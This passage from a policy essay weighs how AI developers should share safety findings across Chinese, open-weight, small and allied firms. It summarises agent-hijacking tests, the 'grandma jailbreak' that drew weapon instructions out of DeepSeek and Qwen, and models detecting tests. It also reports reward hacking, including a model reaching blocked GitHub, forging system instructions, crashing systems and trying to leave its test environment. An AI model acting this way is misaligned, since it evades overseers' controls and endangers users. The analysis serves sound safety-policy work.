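These figures can both be right. The nine companies in SemiAnalysis's sample released about 95 models each, including small variants. The releases also included 116 research models in total, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result toward its other sizes. If a company tests the largest of ten versions and publishes the result, it meets Concordia's standard, but SemiAnalysis credits it with one release in ten. SemiAnalysis warned against using these shares to rank the companies' safety, because the companies name and count versions differently.

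Neither count measures how much testing happens in private. DeepSeek, for example, says it evaluates its models' safety and attacks them to look for weaknesses, but a general statement like that was not treated as a result. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so its 3.6% figure cannot show how far behind Chinese companies are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major models and ranked highest in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). However, American companies have no general federal duty to disclose accidents publicly, and the public first heard of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face.

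Incentives may explain much of the gap. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Shanghai conference, describes Chinese laboratories as treating safety mostly as a matter of compliance, and Chinese regulators as still focused on politically sensitive content. Concordia thinks official concern is shifting from what AI can say to what it can do. The September framework supports Concordia's view, but it is only guidance, and a company that does only what the law requires will not change much in response.

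### The DeepSeek evaluation

The most quoted evidence against Chinese models comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025, the center reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

The test concerned *agent hijacking*. For example, a user asks an agent to sort some emails, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of them to send the user's password elsewhere. A safe agent ignores the hidden instruction. The twelvefold ratio alone does not show how often DeepSeek's agents failed. Their rate would be 12% if the American rate were 1%, and 60% if it were 5%.

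In a separate test, the evaluators asked openly for harmful help using a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's model complied 94% of the time, compared with 8% for the American models. Other developers had already built defences against such known techniques.

The figure is for R1-0528, a model from May 2025, and DeepSeek has since released its V4 series. It cannot show whether DeepSeek improved its safeguards after reading the evaluation, which is what a company deciding whether to share most needs to know. The Center's lack of neutrality is a weaker objection. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on Chinese firms, but outsiders could download the model and check the results.

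The 12-times figure appeared again in June 2026 in *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Remler argues that China's AI rules are "an instrument of political control" and are not about safety in the Western sense. He previously led AI policy in a State Department technology office. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving funded the report, though the think tank says it keeps full editorial control. Remler's description fits the rules on political content well but leaves out much of China's guidance. The 2025 version of the framework had already warned that AI could help with biological weapons and replicate itself beyond human control.

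Remler, a critic of Chinese AI, also wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. He has counted only three so far, all weeks or months late. His aim is to protect Americans, but Chinese developers could read the assessments too, so his proposal is close to a system for warning them about flaws in their models.

Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, tried a simpler test in 2025. They used the "grandma jailbreak", which asks the model to play a grandmother reciting dangerous instructions as a bedtime story. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave them instructions for making anthrax and explosives. People had used the trick on ChatGPT three years earlier, so engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba had had years to read about it. OpenAI had long since stopped it from working.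 The researchers did not report a success rate over many attempts, so their test shows that the trick can work but not how often.

Not every comparison favours American models. Neo Research measured how often models recognise that they are being tested, the ability behind the imaginary company's deception warning. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did so nearly 80% of the time, more than any other model. The firm's co-founder Clement Neo said that Western laboratories had invested heavily in alignment research on this danger, while Chinese ones had concentrated on capability. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily cheat on it, but American developers clearly have not solved the problem either.

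### Findings from Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have findings that American companies could use. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, looked through Chinese developers' 2026 technical papers for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Colville also wrote the China Media Project's account of the grandma jailbreak, so the two pieces are not independent judgements of Chinese AI safety.

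He found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. It disclosed that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub even though DeepSeek had blocked its access through other channels, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Moonshot reported that its agents sometimes crashed its computers during training. In June Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper arguing that reward hacking is an inevitable result of continued training towards an imperfect goal, and that no single fix will remove it. American developers can read all of these warnings.

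Alibaba also published a test in late September that compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 tried too. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. The publication gave OpenAI and Anthropic a rival's findings about their models for free. It is unclear whether they acted on them, just as it is unclear whether DeepSeek acts on American findings.

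The Chinese state can close such channels. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said they were all public already. The list later disappeared from its website, where Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules also require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. None of the papers Colville read describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside company. This may mean that no such accident has happened in China, or that nobody has disclosed one.

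Some Chinese specialists want a more regular exchange. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of a new group on AI safety standards in 2026. At its first meeting in March he proposed that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. If American and Chinese testers accepted one another's results, a laboratory could act on a foreign warning without repeating every experiment. Chinese specialists also take part in shared scientific work. For example, a researcher from Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

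### Beijing's terms for talks

Before the September talks with Washington, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's position. CCTV set out two conditions: that the two countries first distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and that the United States prove any rules apply to its own companies before asking China to restrict its models or disclose their risks. CCTV named Anthropic and asked why Washington did not first investigate it and subject it to outside audits.

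The Center for American Progress thinks that any serious discussion would have to start with the first condition, and that the United States already comes close to meeting the second. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from 2028. American officials had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese open-weight models.

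The first condition would be easy to apply to the deception warning. But the deception repair is dual-use, so the two governments could argue for months about how to classify it.

Chinese officials worry that safety talks are a way to hold their companies back. In July President Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". On 14 September, when Reuters asked about Amodei's call to slow down, China's foreign ministry replied that threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. Many of the people Asia Society spoke to in Shanghai wanted Washington to take Chinese firms off the Entity List as a sign of goodwill. The US government has instead tightened restrictions. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a state-media article from People's Daily Online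 that calls for cooperation, notes that by early November Washington had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

These terms apply to negotiations between governments, and an American company needs no Chinese agreement to publish a warning.

### Whether low uptake weakens the duty

A developer may have a poor safety record because it ignores the findings it receives or because nobody has sent it any. Sharing a finding is useful only in the second case, so its value depends on how much it raises the chance that the developer will fix the problem. The figures below are invented.

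| Laboratory | Chance it acts if told | Chance it acts if not told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Careless because uninformed | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Indifferent | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

A message to the uninformed laboratory does more than twice as much good as one to the careful laboratory, even though the uninformed laboratory ignores most messages. The careful laboratory is by far the most likely to act, but it would probably have found the flaw anyway. A sender who considers only how likely a laboratory is to act would therefore choose the wrong recipient.

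The available evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories differ from both of the careless laboratories in the table. DeepSeek and Alibaba could easily have known about the grandma jailbreak, so another warning about it would have achieved little. They may still have lacked a good fix. OpenAI stopped the trick from working on its own models, but other developers could know this without knowing how to build a defence themselves. Some of Asia Society's contacts also argued that American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. These contacts have an obvious interest in saying so, though a company short of chips might well use them for training first.

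If Chinese developers rarely act on warnings because they don't know how to repair the problems, the case for sharing repairs is stronger, and repairs are the findings that advocates of withholding most want to protect. If they have no reason to care, they may ignore a repair too, or use it mainly to improve the product, as DeepSeek did with constitutional AI. A company can test which explanation is right by sharing a small repair that adds almost nothing to capability and checking whether the next Chinese models use it.

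The uncertainty matters much less for the deception warning. Like the American warning to Moscow, it is worth sending even if the recipient will probably ignore it. Businesses that use the laboratory's model can also act on the warning. Microsoft, for example, has offered DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers, and could add a filter or stop offering the model if DeepSeek ignored a report about a flaw in it.

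Low uptake is a stronger reason for caution with the safeguard bypass, because a laboratory that receives it and does nothing still has a working attack that could leak. Before sending Zhipu the passage, the company could ask for a named engineer and a repair date. Afterwards it can download Zhipu's next open-weight model and test whether the passage still works.

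## Open-weight developers, where telling one may mean telling everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched everyone back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but existing copies would keep working on other people's computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two releases to show why open-weight models need their own safety methods.

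People who download a model can also switch off any filter the developer supplied and use further training to remove the refusals built into the model itself. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A business that retrains a model on its own harmless documents can also weaken the safeguards by accident.

A developer that hosts its own model can give every user a fix at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fix for an open-weight model works only if the developers who built on it choose to install it. Three of the framework's eight authors work for Zhipu, so the firm understands that this limits what it could do with a warning.

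### The safeguard bypass in three cases

Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model that the safeguard bypass works on, and its developer needs ten days to fix the model. The figures in this example are invented.

If the model is closed and Google hosts it, Google repairs its own servers, and all 1,000 businesses have the repair on the tenth day without doing anything. Until then, Google can filter out the passage and close accounts that use it.

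Now suppose the model is Zhipu's, and Zhipu hears of the bypass two weeks before it publishes the weights. It has time to repair the model, and it can postpone the release if the work takes longer. Every downloaded copy will then contain the repair.

If Zhipu hears of the bypass the day after release, when the 1,000 businesses are already running their own copies, it can still publish a repaired version ten days later, but each business has to install it. Suppose 600 do so after 30 days on average, and the other 400 never do.

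The last column counts business-days, meaning one business running a vulnerable model for one day.

| Who hears of the bypass | Who can act | How fast the repair arrives | Who is exposed if the news leaks | Business-days in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, which hosts its own model | Google | Ten days, for everyone | Google's customers, for up to ten days | 10,000 |
| Zhipu, before release | Zhipu | Before anyone has a copy | Users of any hosted preview | 0 |
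| Zhipu, after release | Zhipu, then each business | Weeks, months or never | Everyone with an unrepaired copy | 170,000 |

In all three cases a leak also exposes users of any other model that the passage defeats.

The 400 businesses that never install the repair account for 146,000 of the 170,000 business-days. If Zhipu's engineers worked twice as fast, the total would fall by less than 2%, whereas the same speedup at Google would halve Google's total. Persuading 200 of the 400 to install the repair when the other businesses do would cut the total to 105,000. After release, a company that wants to protect people should therefore worry more about who hears of the repair than about how quickly Zhipu writes it.

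Zhipu also cannot quietly fix other people's copies. When it publishes new weights, it tells everyone that the old ones have a flaw, and a skilled reader can compare the two versions to look for it, as attackers do with ordinary software fixes.

A fix that arrives after a model's release mostly helps people who want it. A business whose model might deceive it, or obey an instruction hidden in an email, has good reason to install the new version. A criminal will keep the old copy or use one with the safeguards removed. Because he can remove the safeguards from a model he has downloaded, a leaked method for bypassing them helps him little there. It helps him more with closed models, whose safeguards he cannot remove.

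A warning about a safeguard is therefore most useful before the weights are published, and some developers leave time for one. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on its own services on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding software flaws than planned. Zhipu published them two weeks later (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners had tested the model before wider access began.

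Such a short window creates two problems for an American company. If it needed an export licence to explain its repair to Zhipu, and the Commerce Department took the full ninety days, the answer would have come in mid-November. The company might also want to let the developers of closed models finish their repairs before it tells Zhipu. If they need ten days and Zhipu then needs another ten, the weights will be public before Zhipu finishes. To avoid that, the company would have to tell everyone at once, which raises the risk of a leak, or persuade Zhipu to postpone the release.

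### Whom to tell once copies are public

The model's original developer is usually the first to inform, because it knows the model best and many people will look to it for a new version. Zhipu also has some practice at keeping flaws secret. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Zhipu's claim that it found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. Only 53 were public at the time, and Zhipu said it was keeping the others confidential while it notified the projects. This is only weak evidence of how Zhipu would treat a flaw in its own model, because the account is Zhipu's own and concerns other people's software.

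For the largest models, companies that host copies may be even more important. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes. Few small businesses own machines with that much memory, so many will rent access from a cloud company that does. That company can add a filter or replace the model for all its customers, much as Google can. Telling one large host could protect hundreds of businesses that would never have installed a fix themselves.

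An American company could tell American hosts of GLM-5.3 without telling Zhipu. This would usually avoid the licence problem and would protect the hosts' customers, but users of Zhipu's own service would remain exposed. As in Microsoft's programme, each additional recipient could also leak the passage, so the company could start with the few hosts that serve the most customers.

Distribution platforms such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope have less control. They can put a notice on a model's page or remove the model, but Casper and colleagues say platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Somebody may also upload a modified copy under another name, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original model do not reliably carry over to such copies. Researchers have developed ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier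 model it came from, and platforms could use these methods to find the copies that need a notice.

The businesses that adapt a model are usually too numerous to warn privately, so they need a public warning that describes the type of flaw but leaves out the passage. They also need to know whether retraining could undo a repair, since the releaser's tests do not cover later changes.

Remler would warn users and hosts through the US government. He wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue alerts about advanced Chinese models, and the Commerce Department to set good practices for cloud companies that test and monitor them. A developer could give its finding to these agencies, which already have reason to contact American hosts. But the agencies cannot fix the original model, so if the developer tells only them, most copies around the world will remain unchanged.

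### Repairs that survive alteration

The value of telling a developer before release depends on whether it can build in a safeguard that later users will not remove. Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned most of what it knows. Laboratories have reported that some of these safeguards withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment to the model's weights. But Casper and colleagues report that the best withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

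In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for suspicious terms, and in one version a small AI model then examined the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filter that used the small AI model added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

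The researchers then retrained the models on text about the missing subjects to see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still did poorly on questions about those subjects. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

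For comparison, the researchers used *circuit breaking*, which is extra training that disrupts how a finished model processes dangerous topics.

| Challenge | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile retraining | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Harmless retraining | Resists | Soon fails | Not reported |
| Dangerous text supplied with the question | Fails | Resists | Resists |
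| Hostile retraining and supplied text combined | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A filtered model can therefore still use a dangerous document that somebody gives it. The researchers point out that a person who has the document could also read it without the model, so the model may add little.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that 10,000 steps of retraining is a great obstacle. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. Good text for the retraining may be harder to obtain. The documents and questions they used were comparatively harmless, yet an earlier team had spent more than $200,000 making them. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed, as a precaution. Any developer can therefore copy the repair without receiving a ready-made collection of the most worrying text.

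It is uncertain whether filtering works at the scale of current models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering became more effective as models grew, but calls for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. It also warns that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

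The evidence from a commercial release is mixed. OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that researchers later judged the filtering ineffective. OpenAI also retrained the model as an attacker might and found that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model's limited ability may explain that result better than the filter does. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. American companies could usefully share the procedure with other open-weight developers, since it shows how dangerous a model could become after other people modify it.

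Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies. For example, models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist attempts to make them toxic. Deception is also a tendency, so filtering would probably not replace the deception repair, which changes the model after its initial training. Businesses that adapt the repaired model might accidentally undo the repair, so they would need a test for whether the deception had returned.

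Filtering also has to happen much earlier than other repairs. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it could not have filtered the original data in the two weeks before it published the weights. A developer needs to know about a filter before it trains the base model, which may be months before outsiders hear of the finished model. Publishing the method is therefore better than waiting for a particular release. Zhipu already knows about this method, since Tse and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* and call filtering one of the most durable defences, though they do not say whether Zhipu uses it.

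### Two objections about proliferation

Some people may object that a finding will spread if a company gives it to an open-weight developer. Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its computing software along with Kimi K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A developer that publishes this much might well explain the deception repair in its next report. Even if it agreed not to, anyone could download a model that the repair had made more reliable.

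This objection also applies to allies. If an American company gives the deception repair to Mistral, and Mistral uses it in an open-weight model, the Chinese military can download the result. Under Sheehan's test, the American company would have to count the strategic harm from everyone who might use the model, not only from Mistral. The company could share the same repair more safely with an allied firm that keeps its weights private.

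The objection is much weaker for a warning, which the company could publish anyway. It also understates the difference between a repair that protects against misuse and one that improves performance. If Zhipu removed hazardous biology from a model's training data, every later user would receive a model with less information about making weapons, so the company that shared the repair would want it to spread.

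Others object to open release itself and do not want to support it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", as Krywko reports. His employer sells access to closed models, but people without that interest also see a danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that releasing some models openly might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards. Remler thinks the spread of Chinese models also makes other countries dependent on technology that Beijing can influence. On this view, American help would make the models more attractive, and developers might take less care if they expected others to find their mistakes.

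Withholding a report of a safeguard bypass seems unlikely to have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3's weights, because it had other reasons to publish them. Demand for the model overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days, and Krywko suggests that releasing the weights could spread the model by letting other companies run it on their own. In Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, Moonshot says that an open ecosystem is the best environment for a technology as far-reaching as human-level AI. Refusing to help would be a good way to discourage open release if developers depended on that help.

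A warning can even give a developer a reason not to release a model. Tse and colleagues say developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses a line for unacceptable danger. If an American company ran the pathogen test on a hosted preview and reported an alarming score, its report would be an argument against publishing the weights while the developer could still withhold them. A company that already opposed the release should still report the score, preferably before the weights are published.

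Open release also makes faults easier to find. Outsiders can examine the model's internal workings, repeat the developer's tests and try attacks that a closed model's host would block. Tse and colleagues admit that this benefit depends on somebody having the skill to find the faults and somebody else acting on them. Companies that refused to report faults to open-weight developers would give up part of the benefit that makes the risk more tolerable.

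*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that closed models can have a similar weakness. Many developers let customers retrain a closed model through an online service, and researchers have removed safeguards that way for less than twenty cents. It concludes that restricting open weights does not address the underlying vulnerability. But the host of a closed model can inspect what customers submit and withdraw the service, whereas Zhipu cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The similarity gives closed developers a reason to share with one another their defences against retraining, but it does not make the two kinds of release equally risky.

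The second objection is therefore strongest against continuing technical help, such as sending engineers to improve each new model. A company can refuse that help and still report a flaw, for the sake of people who did not choose how the developer would release its model.

### Kimi K3 and the American exemption

American and British testers jointly examined Kimi K3 before its weights were public. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported the results on 24 July, three days before the release. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The test shows that outsiders can examine a model during the short period when its developer can still change every copy. It is unclear whether the testers told Moonshot, the developer, about any particular weakness.

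The low score also makes a safeguard bypass less urgent, at least for cyberattacks, because bypassing a weaker model's safeguards helps a criminal less. GLM-5.3 is more concerning. On Zhipu's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though it trailed them by a wider margin at turning flaws into attacks. A company with time to warn only one of the two developers should therefore consider what each model can do as well as how many people use it.

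Kimi K3 set off a debate in Silicon Valley about whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). The Trump administration reportedly considered acting against the models, but American technology companies objected. According to the Center for American Progress, by September the administration had not acted and had exempted Chinese open-weight models from its "voluntary framework" for advanced AI.

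The government has not published the framework, which follows from an executive order of 2 June, so outsiders cannot check exactly what the exemption covers. The think tank calls the framework a secret licensing system in practice. American developers have faced restrictions, including the June controls on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's agreement to limit its release of GPT-5.6. An American company might reasonably resent giving free safety advice to a rival that escapes these rules.

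But the exemption also makes private warnings more important. If the framework does not cover Kimi K3, officials have no occasion under it to ask whether Moonshot has repaired a known flaw before American businesses download the model. Government testers can still examine the model, as they did in July, but they cannot make Moonshot wait. The government could, without Moonshot's consent, ask American cloud companies to check for reported flaws before they offer a Chinese model. Until it does, a company that discovers a flaw must decide for itself whether to tell Moonshot, the hosts or both, and it may have only ten days.

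## Small startups and developers in allied countries

An American company has little security reason to keep a safety finding from a startup in Ohio or a large developer in France. But neither belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so both may learn of it late or not at all. Whether that matters depends on why a developer would be owed the finding.

### Four tests and three firms

A company might owe a safety finding to its direct competitors, to firms whose models could cause the harm it describes, to firms that rely on the company's models or methods, or to firms that can act on it. Three hypothetical firms show how much the answer depends on which test is used.

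The first is a ten-person startup that retrains the imaginary American company's open-weight model to help biologists design enzymes. The second is a national champion in an allied country, which trains large closed models near the frontier with its government's support. The third is a thirty-person laboratory whose model has an architecture, or internal structure, unlike that of other developers' models. The laboratory copied its reward method from one of the American company's papers.

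| Test | Biology startup | National champion | Unusual laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competes directly | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Could cause the harm | Yes for pathogens, hardly for loss of control | Yes for both | Unknown |
| Relies on the company | Yes, on its model | No | Yes, on its published method |
| Can act on the news | Yes, if the instructions are simple | Yes | Yes on a warning, perhaps not on a repair |

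The competition test roughly matches current practice, since the Forum's members compete with one another. Rivals at the same level often encounter the same flaws and can reciprocate. But the carmaker in the earlier example should warn its competitor because both use the same faulty brake part. It would have just as much reason to warn a tractor maker that uses the part, although the two firms share no customers.

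The test of who could cause the harm fits better with the idea that a company owes its warning to the people a model endangers. Bryson's *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) defended a similar principle when European drafters proposed adjusting developers' duties to their size: "What matters is the scale of the harms, not the provider." ACM Europe TPC (2024), a policy committee of the computing society ACM, also warned that models below the most advanced tier could create serious risks if their developers lacked good safety practices.

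On this test, the biology startup has a stronger claim than many larger firms to learn that retraining on harmless documents can weaken a model's refusals. But the ability to cause harm is also a reason to withhold some details, and a firm whose model already knows a lot of biology is a poor recipient for the answer key to the pathogen test. That ability is also hard to judge for the unusual laboratory, because nobody knows what its model will be able to do once it is larger.

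Startups have the strongest claim to a developer's safety findings when they rely on that developer's model, just as the engineer who designed a bridge owes drivers more of a warning about its collapse than a fellow driver does. European law partly reflects this. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) sets out how developers should document their models for the firms that build on them, but it exempts open-source models that meet certain conditions, unless they pose the most serious risks. A startup could therefore depend entirely on a model whose developer has no such duty to document it. However, reliance does not show how urgent a finding is, since most people who download the same model may use it for low-stakes work such as writing advertisements.

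Whether a startup can act on a safety finding depends partly on how the sender explains it. A team of ten biologists and programmers may be unable to reproduce a long paper on reward design, but they can stop using a faulty version of a model if somebody tells them which one. If companies owed findings only to firms able to act on them, they could avoid the duty to small startups by writing findings that only a safety team could understand.

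It therefore makes sense to use the tests for different decisions. A firm has a claim to a warning if it could cause the harm or if it relies on the company. Its ability to act on the warning should determine how the company words it and whether the company also tells somebody who can help. Competition might justify asking a large rival to pay for a repair, but it is no reason to leave out a firm that is not a rival. By this reasoning, the company should get the deception warning to all three firms: the startup because it uses the company's model, the laboratory because it copied the method, and the national champion because its model could cause the same harm.

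### The European code of practice

The final version of the European code appeared in July 2025. It is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The national champion would probably be one of them if it sold its models in Europe, but the other two firms probably would not.

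In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, make several allowances for small and medium-sized signatories:

- They may put less detail in the safety report that each signatory sends to the European AI Office, the body that supervises these developers.
- They may make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, where a larger company would normally use a committee or an independent body.
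- They may ask the AI Office for help with monitoring a released model and with arranging outside evaluations.
- They may be exempt from some reporting commitments.

These allowances reduce what a small developer must do but do not entitle it to anything a larger developer has learned. Signatories only recognise the advantages of "sharing model evaluations methods and/or infrastructure" and accept that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information about serious risks. Both statements are in the preamble, not among the ten commitments.

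The second draft went further and explicitly encouraged larger firms to share their evaluations and related data, according to Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025). That paper, a comment on the third draft, calls the change disappointing. Hugging Face has an interest in more sharing because it hosts open models, but the final text is consistent with its complaint.

A warning could still reach developers indirectly through the code. When signatories list a model's risks, they must consider relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. They must also update their safety report if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model undermines their case that their own model is safe. If the American company gave the deception warning to the AI Office and the Office passed it on, a national champion that had signed would have to consider it. The startup and the unusual laboratory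 would have no such obligation and might never see the warning.

More developers may also need these rules than the drafters expected. In a published Q&A, the drafters predicted that the strictest duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted this because small teams increasingly reach leading performance by building on open models.

### What keeps small firms out

Money is the most obvious barrier, since members of the Frontier Model Forum have to help fund it. Fees at other AI bodies vary widely. Top-tier membership of a foundation for open-source AI projects costs $350,000 and includes a guaranteed seat on its governing board (Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*). AI Forum New Zealand sets its fees by revenue, charging its largest corporate members $17,500 a year and medium-sized ones $9,000. Neither body exists mainly to exchange safety findings, but the New Zealand scale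 shows how a safety body could admit poorer firms. Even with lower fees, the startup could not join the Frontier Model Forum, which accepts only firms that work at frontier scale.

Security is harder to provide cheaply. Under the European code, developers of the most advanced closed models must protect them against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That standard covers model weights, not other companies' secrets, but someone who wanted the safeguard bypass might make a similar effort. The startup has only ten employees, and perhaps none works on security.

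A small firm also lacks people to read a finding and check whether it applies. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of a serious risk. They name four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. One employee who tested for each in turn would need 80 business days, or about four months. The startup probably does not have to do this, but it would have to do some of the same work to find out whether the deception had survived its retraining.

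Written guidance helps small firms only if they can use it. ACT, a trade association for app developers, complained that the third draft lacked templates and tools designed for small firms and in effect held them to the same standards as large ones. When the UK government consulted on a security code for AI, respondents doubted that there were enough skilled people to carry it out. The government then wrote a guide to help organisations, particularly small and medium-sized ones, follow the code.

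The risk of leaks is a reason to exclude even competent small firms. Suppose each recipient of the safeguard bypass has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients, 18% with twenty and 63% with a hundred. Adding the startup to a list of twenty raises the chance by less than one percentage point, so excluding it does little to protect the secret. But a company that admitted every small firm for that reason would soon have a hundred recipients.

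Sharing safety findings only within a closed group also gives its members a commercial advantage. They can repair a flaw before customers notice it, while a startup may learn of the same flaw from an accident. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies make up its operating board, so the firms that benefit from keeping the group small also oversee the body that decides whether to expand it. These firms may sincerely believe that secrecy is necessary. Outsiders could test this by asking them to publish a general warning after they have repaired their own models. By then the warning could do members little harm, so security would be a poor excuse for refusing.

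### Free tools and public channels

Large developers already give away some safety tools. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight models that check whether a request or an answer breaks a set of safety rules. Anthropic's Petri uses AI agents to hold simulated conversations with a model and look for deception and other misconduct. Developers also publish research papers and system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model. The European code lists offering tools to other actors as an example of a safety measure.

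The biology startup could put one of the filters in front of its model without joining anything or revealing its product to a competitor. But a general filter might miss a dangerous question phrased in specialist language, so somebody at the startup would have to check. Petri could also help the unusual laboratory if the laboratory's model can hold a conversation, because Petri tests how a model behaves, not how it works inside.

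Governments also offer help. The *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from ISED, Canada's industry department, builds on commitments by G7 leaders and covers even the smallest firms. But it is for businesses that use AI, and a startup cannot learn about a newly discovered flaw in its model from general advice. The startup needs an alert that names the affected models, perhaps on the original model's download page.

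### Allies and firms between the blocs

Developers usually don't need an export licence to share findings with a recipient in an allied country. Knowing that the recipient is in an allied country also helps them judge what Americans would lose if it became more capable, but it helps much less in judging whether the recipient can keep a secret or will fix its model.

A country's alliances are not enough to tell whether its AI companies have published safety policies. METR's count of twelve companies with such policies included G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, but not Mistral of France. A published policy does not prove that a company behaves well, and Mistral has since taken on similar duties by signing the European code, as have Aleph Alpha of Germany and Cohere of Canada.

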